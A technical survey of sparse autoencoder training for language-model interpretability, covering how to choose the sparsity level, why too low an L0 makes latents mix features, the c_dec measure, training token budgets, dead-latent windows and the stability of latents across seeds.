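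### One λ, three sparsity levels

People who train ReLU SAEs can't set L0 directly, so they often copy λ instead. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which uses λ = 5, included a small table showing the effect of that value at three sites. The SAEs in the table all had 131,072 latents and the same training schedule.

| Site | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 | Normalised error at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
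| One-layer model, MLP | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 0.066 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 | 0.125 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 | 0.163 |

Anthropic had already scaled the activations so that λ would mean the same thing across models, but L0 still differed by a factor of two at λ = 5. Raising λ from 2 to 10 also cut L0 by different amounts, about fivefold at the first site and nine- or tenfold at the other two. To match the first site's L0 of 38.7, the four-layer MLP would need a λ of about 8.6, if we interpolate linearly between its L0 at λ = 5 and λ = 10.

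λ sets the penalty for activity. A latent stays active if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, so the number of active latents depends on the data as well as on λ. A fixed λ could even be better than a fixed L0 if some sites have more features active at once. But copying λ = 5 doesn't reproduce a sparsity level, so anyone who copies it still has to measure L0.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) shows the same thing within a single model. It trained ReLU SAEs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for several spatial-reasoning tasks in several languages, with λ = 0.001 chosen from four candidates. The resulting L0 ranged from 219 for one task in Arabic to 301 for another in English, so a comparison of active latent counts across tasks would partly reflect this variation.

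### Why the loss rewards mixed latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from what an SAE does when it can't use enough latents. In the earlier example, "animal" points along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), so a dog gives the activation vector (1, 1). Suppose 40% of tokens are about dogs, 40% about other animals, and 20% about neither. The dictionary has two latents, which is enough, but only one may be active at a time.

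With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs other animals perfectly. For dogs it has to leave out either "animal" or "dog", for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Now tilt the "animal" latent to (0.83, 0.55), so that it contains some "dog". The error on other animals rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on dogs falls from 1 to 0.077. The average is

0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154

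which is less than half of what the correct dictionary gets. This is the calculation in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who hold the second latent fixed at (0, 1). If it can move as well, the SAE can do better still. A latent at (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs dogs perfectly and the untilted "animal" latent handles the rest, so the error is zero. That solution is absorption, since the "animal" latent no longer fires on dogs. In both cases the loss prefers a wrong dictionary.

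The effect resembles the hedging that narrow dictionaries cause, but here the SAE has a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested it on five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature but none of the other three.

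When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the latents included a negative amount of the first feature. This could matter a lot in language, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. They give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of negative Harry Potter. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

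They also prove a general result for TopK SAEs without biases. If some inputs have more than k active features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Let i be a feature whose latent fires and j an active feature that misses the cut, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ. Adding a small amount ε of j's direction to i's latent changes the expected error at a rate of

−2 · P · E[mᵢmⱼ]

where P is the probability of this situation and the average is over the cases where it occurs. The rate is negative, so gradient descent will mix the two.

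The condition applies even if k equals the average number of active features, because many tokens will have more than the average, so the pressure to mix features remains. BatchTopK can largely avoid this by giving those tokens extra latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK, but their theorem suggests that TopK might need a higher k than the true L0.

The theorem doesn't quite match the experiments, though. It predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together, even by coincidence, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the trained SAEs had biases, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every token. Including that feature in a latent then helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when the latent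 is active.

### What trade-off plots get wrong

The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

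Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the 50 true features and allowed it five active latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with its mixed latents. The trained SAE also had a lower error at every other L0 they plotted below 11, including an L0 of 1, where its latents bore almost no relation to the true features.

If L0 is too low, a plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore rank a new training method that recovered a model's true features below existing methods. This undermines the usual argument that one SAE design is better than another because it reconstructs better at the same L0.

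The comparison with a perfect SAE is extreme because no real design comes close to it, but *SynthSAEBench*, which has the same first author, found similar reversals between trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, had the best reconstruction and poor latents. When the team put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs' reconstruction improved further, but their latents got worse. The plots aren't always misleading, since JumpReLU and BatchTopK were about equal on both reconstruction and latent quality.

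Reconstruction still matters when the SAE's output will replace the real activations, and researchers still normally compare designs at a matched L0. *ClasSAE* (2026), which aligns latents with labelled classes, compares reconstruction at an L0 of about 380 and leaves out one design because that design sets its own L0. Matching L0 makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it doesn't show whether 380 is a good value for any of the designs.

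### Starting too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether a badly chosen L0 can be fixed partway through training. In the 50-feature model, they started one SAE at an L0 of 2 and another at 20, moved both steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and trained for 5,000 more. The SAE that started too high learned the right features, but the one that started too low still had many wrong latents at the end. Mixed latents seem to be a local minimum that training can't easily leave, while an SAE whose L0 is too high doesn't seem to get stuck in a similar way.

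This suggests that L0 should start high and come down. Anthropic's two recipes already do this by raising λ from zero during training, though neither explains the choice this way. The experiment also suggests that continuing to train a very sparse SAE at a higher L0 to save compute may leave the old mixtures in place.

### A measure of mixing

In a real language model nobody can compare latents with the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a bit of the same common feature, their directions should be more similar to one another. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

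c_dec = (2 / (h(h − 1))) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

where h is the number of latents and dᵢ is the direction of latent i. If two otherwise perpendicular latents of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the same third feature, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Taking the absolute value means that negative mixing counts too.

In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11 across five seeds. It was still lowest near 11 when the 50 features were compressed into 40 dimensions. JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's penalty showed much the same pattern, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ without anyone setting it.

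Weak mixing may be hard to detect with c_dec in a large model. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent had a component of 0.1 along one shared feature, the average would rise only to about 0.0185. c_dec would therefore be better at detecting severe mixing than at finding the exact point where mixing stops.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

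Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They used 500 million tokens and three seeds for each L0. They also used over 100 tasks to measure how well small classifiers could detect labelled concepts from a few latents.

On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, the bend where c_dec begins to rise sharply as L0 falls was at an L0 of about 200, where probing accuracy also peaked. On layer 12 of Gemma, with a billion training tokens, c_dec was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK and between about 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

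They then collected the L0 of SAEs listed in both SAELens and Neuronpedia. Most were below 100, which led them to conclude that the SAEs most researchers use are too sparse, with too few latents active at once and each latent mixing pieces of several features. They suspect, but did not test, that this helps explain why steering with SAE latents has often been disappointing. Pushing on a mixed latent would activate several features at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in the model's training.

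Results from a few layers may not generalize to most public SAEs, which come from many models and vary in width, because the best L0 depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the 50-feature model only 25 latents, the best L0 fell from 11 to 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Similarly, the data in *SynthSAEBench* has 34 active features on average, but its SAEs, which have a quarter as many latents as there are features, mostly did well at an L0 of 25. An L0 of 200 chosen for a dictionary with 32,768 latents may therefore be too high for one with 16,000.

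A peak in probing accuracy is also only modest evidence that an SAE has found the right features, because random dictionary directions did nearly as well as learned ones on single-latent probing in the frozen-decoder experiments described earlier. The differences between sparsity levels are small, too. On layer 12, F1 scores for classifiers that used 16 latents stayed between roughly 0.78 and 0.84 across the whole sweep, from an L0 of 10 to several thousand.

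Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their measure's minimum can be broad and that the measure doesn't track probing results well at high L0. They recommend it mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where those exist. It could be most useful for SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models, where labelled benchmarks are scarce.

They also found signs that one L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. They projected activation vectors onto each latent's direction and plotted the results. Mixed latents should overlap a little with almost everything, which gives a wide hump around zero. The hump was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second hump had appeared at strong positive values. They interpret this to mean that by 750 some latents had become cleaner while others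 had begun to mix. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, also degraded less than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

### Whether a real model has one true L0

In the toy models, each feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, so the number of active features is well defined. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features in language models don't have this form, and that some concepts appear to lie on circles.

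Suppose a model represents the twelve months as evenly spaced points on a circle. An SAE could use four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, and describe each month with at most two of them. It could also use twelve latents, one for each month, with only one active at a time. Both SAEs reconstruct the months perfectly but have different L0 values, and the circle doesn't determine which value is right.

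A related problem arises when many features share a small region of the activation space. According to the theory that Song and colleagues draw on, codes with k active latents are guaranteed to be unique only if every 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent. In a plane, any three directions are linearly dependent, so this holds only for k = 1. If two features from the same plane are active together, other pairs of directions could produce the same vector, and no choice of L0 guarantees finding the original two. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that something similar may happen on a larger scale in real models, since the latents that change from seed to seed occupy a fairly reproducible region.

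Another difficulty is that L0 counts a barely active feature the same as a strong one. When *SynthSAEBench* made feature strengths more variable, its SAEs found the feature directions more accurately but got worse at detecting when each feature was present, because weak activity was hard to distinguish from interference. In a real model, the number of active features may depend on how weak an activation we count.

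Even when a true L0 exists, the choice of L0 can also depend on the purpose. On *SynthSAEBench*, latents at a higher L0 caught more of the cases they should have, but with more false alarms. A researcher screening for rare, dangerous content might accept the false alarms, while one explaining a single output might not.

Even so, L0 can be set too low. If an SAE can't use enough latents, training favors mixing features that occur together, whether or not a unique correct L0 exists. At low L0, c_dec rises sharply on both Gemma and Llama and probing gets worse, as we would expect if this mixing happens in real models. The evidence that 10 or 20 is too low for these models is much stronger than the evidence that 200 is the right number.

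### When k doesn't match the data

Song and colleagues ran a similar test with TopK SAEs. They built synthetic data from 40 random directions, with exactly eight active in each sample, and trained SAEs with 40 latents and values of k from 2 to 16. The latents matched the true directions best at k = 8. The match got worse quickly below 8 and slowly above it. They therefore advise people who are unsure of the right k to set it 20% to 50% above their best guess.

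The peak at 8 could reflect either the true number of active features or the number of dimensions in the data, because both were eight. Any eight linearly independent directions can be combined to give any vector in an eight-dimensional space, so eight active latents are enough whatever the dictionary. The uniqueness condition also fails, because it requires every set of 16 directions to be linearly independent, and this space allows at most eight. The asymmetry is better supported, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it too, in data with 100 dimensions and 11 active features.

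Since nobody knows the true k in a real model, Song and colleagues suggest training SAEs with several seeds at each of several values of k, then looking for the k at which the latents are most consistent across seeds. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs were most consistent at k = 20, the lowest of the six values tested, so a lower k might have been more consistent still. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were both most consistent at k = 80.

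That is the same model and layer for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an L0 of 200 to 250. Choosing L0 by consistency gives a different value from choosing it by their measure of mixing, and the value from consistency fits the old rule of thumb. Song and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction can mean that k is too low and the SAE is reliably learning an incomplete set of latents, which may explain the difference. SAEs with a higher k may also need longer training before their latents settle. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost no latents were stable across seeds at k = 256, even after a billion tokens. Measuring consistency, c_dec and probing on one set of SAEs would help resolve the conflict.

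Two other studies found that k made little difference to the outcomes they measured. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE latents to choose which training examples to generate. It varied k from 10 to 40 with 65,536 latents and concluded that the method wasn't very sensitive to reasonable choices of k. All of those values may be too low by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standards, so the sweep doesn't test their claim. It does show that any damage from a low L0 may not matter for every use.

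*Invariant Atoms* retrained its dictionary for each value of k and measured how selectively the directions responded to meaning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the selectivity score stayed between 1.68 and 1.91. It was 1.88 at k = 4, even though the average cosine between the reconstructions and the original activations was only 0.36. Because the score barely changed when most of the activation was missing, it may also fail to detect mixed latents. But on a DeepSeek model, selectivity fell sharply at the smallest values of k, so the lowest usable k depends on the model.

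### Methods that choose L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried the most direct way to automate the choice, which is to adjust L0 during training until c_dec stops falling. Every 100 steps, their method estimates the slope of c_dec with respect to L0 from the last change in L0 and passes it to a standard optimiser, which picks the next change. L0 starts high because letting it drop too low, even briefly, can do lasting damage.

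The method worked very well on toy models. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because c_dec is nearly flat around the best value and reacts slowly to changes. The user has to choose the starting L0, a learning rate, limits on the size of each step, and a small bias meant to push L0 downwards on flat stretches. The printed formula subtracts this bias from the slope, which would push L0 upwards with an ordinary optimiser, since it moves against the slope. The sign is worth checking before implementing the formula.

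Other methods don't use c_dec:

- The description-length approach of Ayonrinde and colleagues compares only SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that it therefore can't choose an L0 for a fixed width, because SAEs of the same width with different L0 values reconstruct differently.
- Approximate Feature Activation SAEs add latents until the code is as long as the activation vector. If features are perpendicular, the two lengths should match. For the vector (3, 1), for example, activities of 3 and 1 both give a length of √10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the method has an extra loss setting that may affect L0, and that it tends to produce a much higher L0 than most people consider practical.
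- Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, choose a different k for each input, depending on how complex the text is.

AdaptiveK starts with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which rates the complexity of many passages from 0 to 10. A linear probe learns to predict this rating from the activations of the model under study. On Pythia-70M its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, about as good as those of more flexible predictors. The SAE then sets

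k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(u − 0.5)))

where u is the predicted complexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and s controls how steeply k rises. At u = 0.5, k is halfway between its limits. For a sample of texts on Pythia-160M, k ranged from 103 for the simplest to 394 for the most complex.

Yao and colleagues report better reconstruction than SAEs with a fixed sparsity and say their method removes the need for extensive tuning. But the user still chooses k_min, k_max and s, which together determine the average L0. The complexity of a passage is only a rough guide to how many features are active on one of its tokens. Better reconstruction also doesn't show that the method has found the right k for any input, because reconstruction can favour mixed latents when L0 is too low.

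For now, a small sweep is more dependable than any of these methods. It requires no training if a public collection such as Gemma Scope already covers the layer, because c_dec requires only the dictionaries. For 32,768 latents, a GPU can compute the roughly 537 million cosines in blocks. A user could compare SAEs of the same width at the same site, discard any on the steep part of the curve, and check whether a finding holds at two of the remaining L0 values.

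## When to stop training

An SAE's reconstruction error drops quickly at first and then keeps falling slowly for as long as training continues, so there is no obvious point to stop. Most researchers choose the number of training tokens in advance, usually without checking whether the latents are still changing. Far fewer tokens than usual seem to be enough for reconstruction, but what individual latents represent may still be changing after the usual number.

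### Token budgets in use

Published training budgets range from 100 million to 136 billion tokens. The largest comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study that used an SAE to investigate why fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrowly bad answers makes it misbehave more broadly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) followed SAEBench's training setup with a default of 500 million tokens and compared smaller budgets with it.

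| SAE | Latents | Tokens | Training steps | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the SAELens v6 guide | 16,384 | 100 million | 24,000 | 6,100 |
| GPT-2 Small, jbloom | 25,000 | 300 million | Not given | 12,000 |
| SAEBench setup, Ghosh and colleagues | 16,384 | 500 million | 244,000 | 31,000 |
| Small models, Anthropic | 131,072 | 819 million | 200,000 | 6,300 |
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 40 billion | 305,000 | 2,500 |
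| GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 1 million | 65,000 |

Most of the step counts are the number of tokens divided by the batch size. Anthropic's figure of 819 million tokens assumes batches of 4,096, and would be half that with the batches of 2,048 that Anthropic also used. It varies the number of steps according to its scaling laws.

Token counts alone are a poor way to compare these runs. The largest budget is 1,360 times the smallest in tokens but only about 42 times in training steps, because OpenAI used much bigger batches. The GPT-4 SAE was trained on 400 times as many tokens as the SAELens example, but on fewer tokens per latent. Gao and colleagues say they didn't have the compute to train it to convergence.

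If the trend from the smaller GPT-4 SAEs in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" holds, going from 16,000 latents to 16 million multiplies the tokens needed for convergence by about 90, which leaves about 11 times fewer tokens per latent. The paper points out that this trend can't continue forever, since the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

Stopping early also makes other settings matter more. In these experiments, batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) substantially affected the error at a fixed compute budget but made little difference at convergence. The best learning rate for a run to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed budget, so a rate copied from a short run is probably too high for a long one.

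### Reconstruction converges before the latents do

Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. Their training code generates activations in pools. They kept a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 100% of each pool, for totals of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, and compared the smaller runs with the 500-million-token reference.

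Reconstruction was close to the reference early in training. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and k = 80, loss recovered was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 25 million and 0.987 after 500 million (the reference). But this measure makes weak SAEs look better than they are. The 5-million-token run left 2.1% of the loss unrecovered and the reference left 1.3%, so by that count the shorter run was about 60% worse. At 50 million tokens the difference was about 15%.

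The latents themselves took much longer. The next table gives the share of latents that matched one in the reference under the strict rule from earlier, which requires the same partner in both matchings and both cosines to be at least 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues report this share for two of the four SAE types.

| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
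| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The share of matching latents is still rising in every row at 50 million tokens, and for BatchTopK the last doubling of the data raised it by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1. The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. For BatchTopK on Qwen at 50 million tokens, 73% of latents match at a cut-off of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Many latents were therefore becoming more similar to their counterparts in the reference but did not yet match them closely.

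Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on any fixed fraction of the data will eventually learn the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one set of latents achieves it. Real SAEs learn different latents from different seeds, so it is doubtful that both assumptions hold for them. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

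### Steps, seeds and the missing ceiling

It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from data and how much from the number of updates, because the paper contradicts itself. It says that all runs had the same number of optimisation steps, but also that training used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million activations fill 2,441 batches and 500 million fill 244,141.

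In this setup λ rises to its full value over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,441 steps would end with λ at about half strength. Halving the largest λ in the full-length ReLU runs on Gemma more than tripled L0, from 84 to 271, but the 5-million-token run at the largest λ had an L0 of 83. So the small runs probably went through the whole warm-up, either because they reused activations about 100 times or because the warm-up was shorter than the paper says. If they were simply shorter runs, the table above mixes the effect of less data with that of fewer updates.

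Ghosh and colleagues don't report seeds either, but their examples suggest the runs used the same seed. They show three matched pairs of latents from the 5-million and 500-million-token ReLU SAEs. In two of the pairs, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 with 2782, and 1507 with 1507). If the starting weights were independent, the chance of each shared number would be at most 1 in 16,384.

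As with Gemma Scope, a shared seed can make the SAEs look more alike than they are. For example, both matchings pair the two latents numbered 2782, but their average cosine is below 0.2 and their descriptions differ. One responds to the word "average" and nearby mathematics, and the other responds to LaTeX and mathematical formatting. The paper reports that the two matchings agree on a partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma after only 5 million tokens, but some of that agreement may be left over from the starting weights.

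Interpreting the 29% also requires knowing how well two 500-million-token runs agree with each other. If they agreed on only 60% of their latents, 29% would be about half the attainable agreement. Ghosh and colleagues trained no second reference, so the attainable agreement is unknown. The closest evidence is in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, where three TopK SAEs with different seeds each trained on 500 million tokens. About 56% of latents on Pythia-410M and 57% on GPT-2 Small had a counterpart in both of the other SAEs. That study used a looser rule that compares only decoder directions, so the strict figure would probably be lower. The 500-million-token reference is itself an untested default, and a large share of its latents might not reappear with a new seed.

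### Which tokens the SAE sees

The tokens in a 5-million-token budget could also be chosen carefully. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation vector farthest from those already selected. Farthest-point sampling favours unusually long vectors. On Gemma, the average vector length rose by 29% at the smallest budget.

Random selection gave better reconstruction, while farthest-point sampling gave better automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. The better interpretability scores may be due to greater sparsity. At k = 80 and 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE trained on vectors chosen by farthest-point sampling had an L0 of 51 on ordinary text, compared with 80 for the one trained on random vectors. This type of SAE estimates its firing threshold during training, and longer vectors probably raise it. Karvonen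 and colleagues warn that many of the suite's scores depend strongly on sparsity, and Ghosh and colleagues' own ReLU SAEs got higher interpretability scores as they got sparser. A comparison at equal L0 would show whether farthest-point sampling itself helps.

### Scores that fall with more training

Some properties get worse as training goes on. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't systematically reduce absorption, where a general latent stops firing on cases that a specific one covers. In their ReLU results on Gemma, SAEs trained on 500 million tokens had significantly more absorption than the smaller runs at all three budgets, and the gap was largest at the smallest budget. For a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 80, the score (one minus the absorbed fraction, so higher is better) fell from 0.90 at 5 million tokens to 0.75 at 500 million.

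Since absorption lowers the loss, training an SAE longer on the same loss should produce more absorption. The comparable Matryoshka SAE, whose design discourages absorption, improved from 0.93 to 0.98 over the same range.

Chanin followed four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B through 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 checkpoints each. The scores for removing a concept or a spurious correlation declined during training when the test removed 500 latents. At the standard setting of ten latents, the spurious-correlation score still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin takes the declines as evidence against the metrics, because training should make an SAE better. That is probably right for these two metrics, which also fail other checks, but the absorption results show that a falling score can also be a real effect.

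Meanwhile, Gao and colleagues found that recovery of labelled concepts on GPT-4 kept improving throughout training. Stopping at the best score would therefore mean stopping at a different time for each metric.

### Stability through a billion tokens

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tracks the latents directly. The team trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds at each of three values of k, and saved them at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. A latent counts as stable if its nearest neighbour in each of the other two SAEs with the same k has a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

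| k | Stable at 1 billion tokens | Stable among latents that fire | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 64% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 56% | 56% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 16% | 69% |

At k = 64 and k = 128, stability followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply. Excluding latents that reappeared in only one of the other two SAEs, about 15% of latents were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at a billion. Stopping at 50 million because reconstruction looked good would have produced a dictionary made mostly of latents that a new seed would replace.

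At k = 256, the curve stayed near zero throughout, so training on more tokens is unlikely to help. The team found that counting only latents that fire raises the share to 16%, still far below the shares at the other two values of k, and that recalibrating the cut-off for each k doesn't close the gap either. But k = 256 is half of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, so the code is hardly sparse. Since 69% of the latents are dead, the rest must fire on about 10% of tokens on average, compared with 0.8% at k = 64. All three values of k also used the same learning rate, and a dictionary that is mostly dead may just have trained badly.

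The previous section reported that probing accuracy on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B peaked at an L0 of about 200. That figure isn't directly comparable to the stability study's 256, because the two studies used different models, SAE types and widths, and measured different things. Gemma's activation vectors have 2,304 entries, so an L0 of 200 is about 9% of the dimensions. The same fraction of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions would be about 44, below the lowest k in the stability study. Nobody has shown that the best L0 grows in proportion to dimension, so 44 isn't a recommendation. GPT-2 Small is a closer parallel. Gao and colleagues found that its concept recovery rose with k and then fell, and was worse at k = 512, two-thirds of the model's 768 dimensions.

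### Predicting stability from one run

Training several seeds takes a lot of compute, so the same study tests whether one run is enough to tell which latents are stable. It computed six statistics for each latent, including how often and how strongly the latent fires and how much the error rises without it, and trained a simple classifier to predict stability from them.

At k = 64 and a billion tokens, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610. The best single statistic, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The crowded latents were the ones that reappeared, although the team had expected the isolated ones to be stable.

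In a crowded region, almost any direction might find a match, so the team compared when the matched latents fired. Their activity had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with almost zero for the second-best matches, so the matches seem real. A stable latent could still be wrong. If L0 was too low and every seed produced the same mixed latents, they would look both crowded and stable. The study doesn't test for this.

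The method also still needs some extra seeds, because somebody has to train several SAEs once to label the latents. After that, the classifier transfers fairly well to other models. One fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M and 0.772 on GPT-2 Small, though it reached the GPT-2 score only after the statistics were rescaled for that model. It transfers worse across training lengths. A classifier fitted at 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on the same SAEs at a billion tokens, so a user would need one fitted at about the same number of tokens as their own SAEs.

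All the seeds used the same data order, which the team thinks makes latents easier to match across seeds. The 64% figure at k = 64 may therefore be somewhat higher than it would be for independent runs.

### Schedules tie the result to the planned end

Many recipes change the learning rate or λ according to the fraction of the run completed. An SAE taken halfway through a 1-billion-token run therefore differs from one produced by a planned 500-million-token run, even though both have seen 500 million tokens.

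In a 200,000-step run with Anthropic's April 2024 schedules, λ reaches its full value at step 10,000 and the learning rate starts to fall at step 160,000. Raising λ gradually gives latents time to become useful before the penalty can stop them from activating. Gao and colleagues used the same λ warm-up on their GPT-4 baselines instead of a method for reviving dead latents. Each update is noisy because it is based on a small sample of the data, so lowering the learning rate at the end helps the weights settle.

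Training schedules vary considerably. Stevens notes that Google warmed up the learning rate over 1,000 steps and that OpenAI used no decay. He prefers a cosine curve that starts falling right after the warm-up, which makes the learning rate at almost every step depend on when training is planned to end. Anthropic's later JumpReLU recipe raises the sparsity coefficient λ over all of training, so stopping halfway would produce an SAE never trained under the full sparsity penalty.

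Gao and colleagues tried several kinds of learning rate decay, but none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed for convergence. They kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over recent steps, which also smooths out noise. With a constant rate, a researcher can watch the error and stop when it flattens. However, adding decay to SAEs trained for a fixed compute budget seemed to reduce the number of dead latents.

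A researcher can test a planned token budget without training two SAEs from scratch. Suppose the plan is 500 million tokens, with the learning rate decaying over the last 20%. The researcher trains at a constant learning rate to 400 million tokens, saves a copy, and then decays the original run until 500 million. The copy continues at the constant rate to 800 million and then decays until 1 billion. This produces two finished SAEs to compare and takes 1.1 billion tokens, instead of 1.5 billion for two separate runs. Because the SAEs share their first 400 million tokens, good agreement between them would only show that the latents had stopped changing. Showing that the latents are reproducible would still require a second seed.

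The loss alone isn't enough to decide when to stop training. Anthropic saw L0 fall by 30% at almost the same loss, as described earlier, but had changed width and training time together. On Qwen, Ghosh and colleagues kept both λ and width fixed. At one value of λ, L0 rose from 502 at 5 million tokens to 788 at 500 million, while loss recovered rose only from 0.984 to 0.989. On Gemma with 16,384 latents, L0 sometimes fell instead. Someone who tunes λ on short runs to hit a target L0 should therefore check L0 again after a full-length run.

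### How long a latent must be silent to count as dead

The 10-million-token rule for dead latents, which Gao and colleagues took from Anthropic, also appears in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Some BatchTopK training code uses five batches instead, or 20,480 tokens at 4,096 tokens per batch.

Consider a latent for a rare concept that fires on one token in 100,000. If its firings are independent, the chance that it stays silent for W tokens is

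(1 − 1/100,000)^W ≈ e^(−W/100,000)

For W = 20,480, the probability that this healthy latent never fires within the window is e^(−0.205), or about 81%. For W = 10 million, it is e^(−100), which is effectively zero. The shorter window would therefore label the latent dead most of the time.

Short windows work even worse on real text, because rare concepts come in clusters. If the latent fires ten times in one document and then not for a million tokens, its average rate is the same, but the chance that it never fires in a 20,480-token window rises to about 98%. With the long window, that chance is still below 0.01%. Shuffling the activations reduces the effect of clustering.

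The dead label matters because the extra loss term in Gao and colleagues' recipe trains up to 512 dead latents to fit the error left by the rest of the SAE. If a working latent that rarely fires is labelled dead, this term pulls it towards whatever the SAE is currently failing to reconstruct, even when the latent's own concept is absent. Gao and colleagues found that results weren't very sensitive to the term's weight or the number of latents in it, but they report no such test for the window used to label latents dead.

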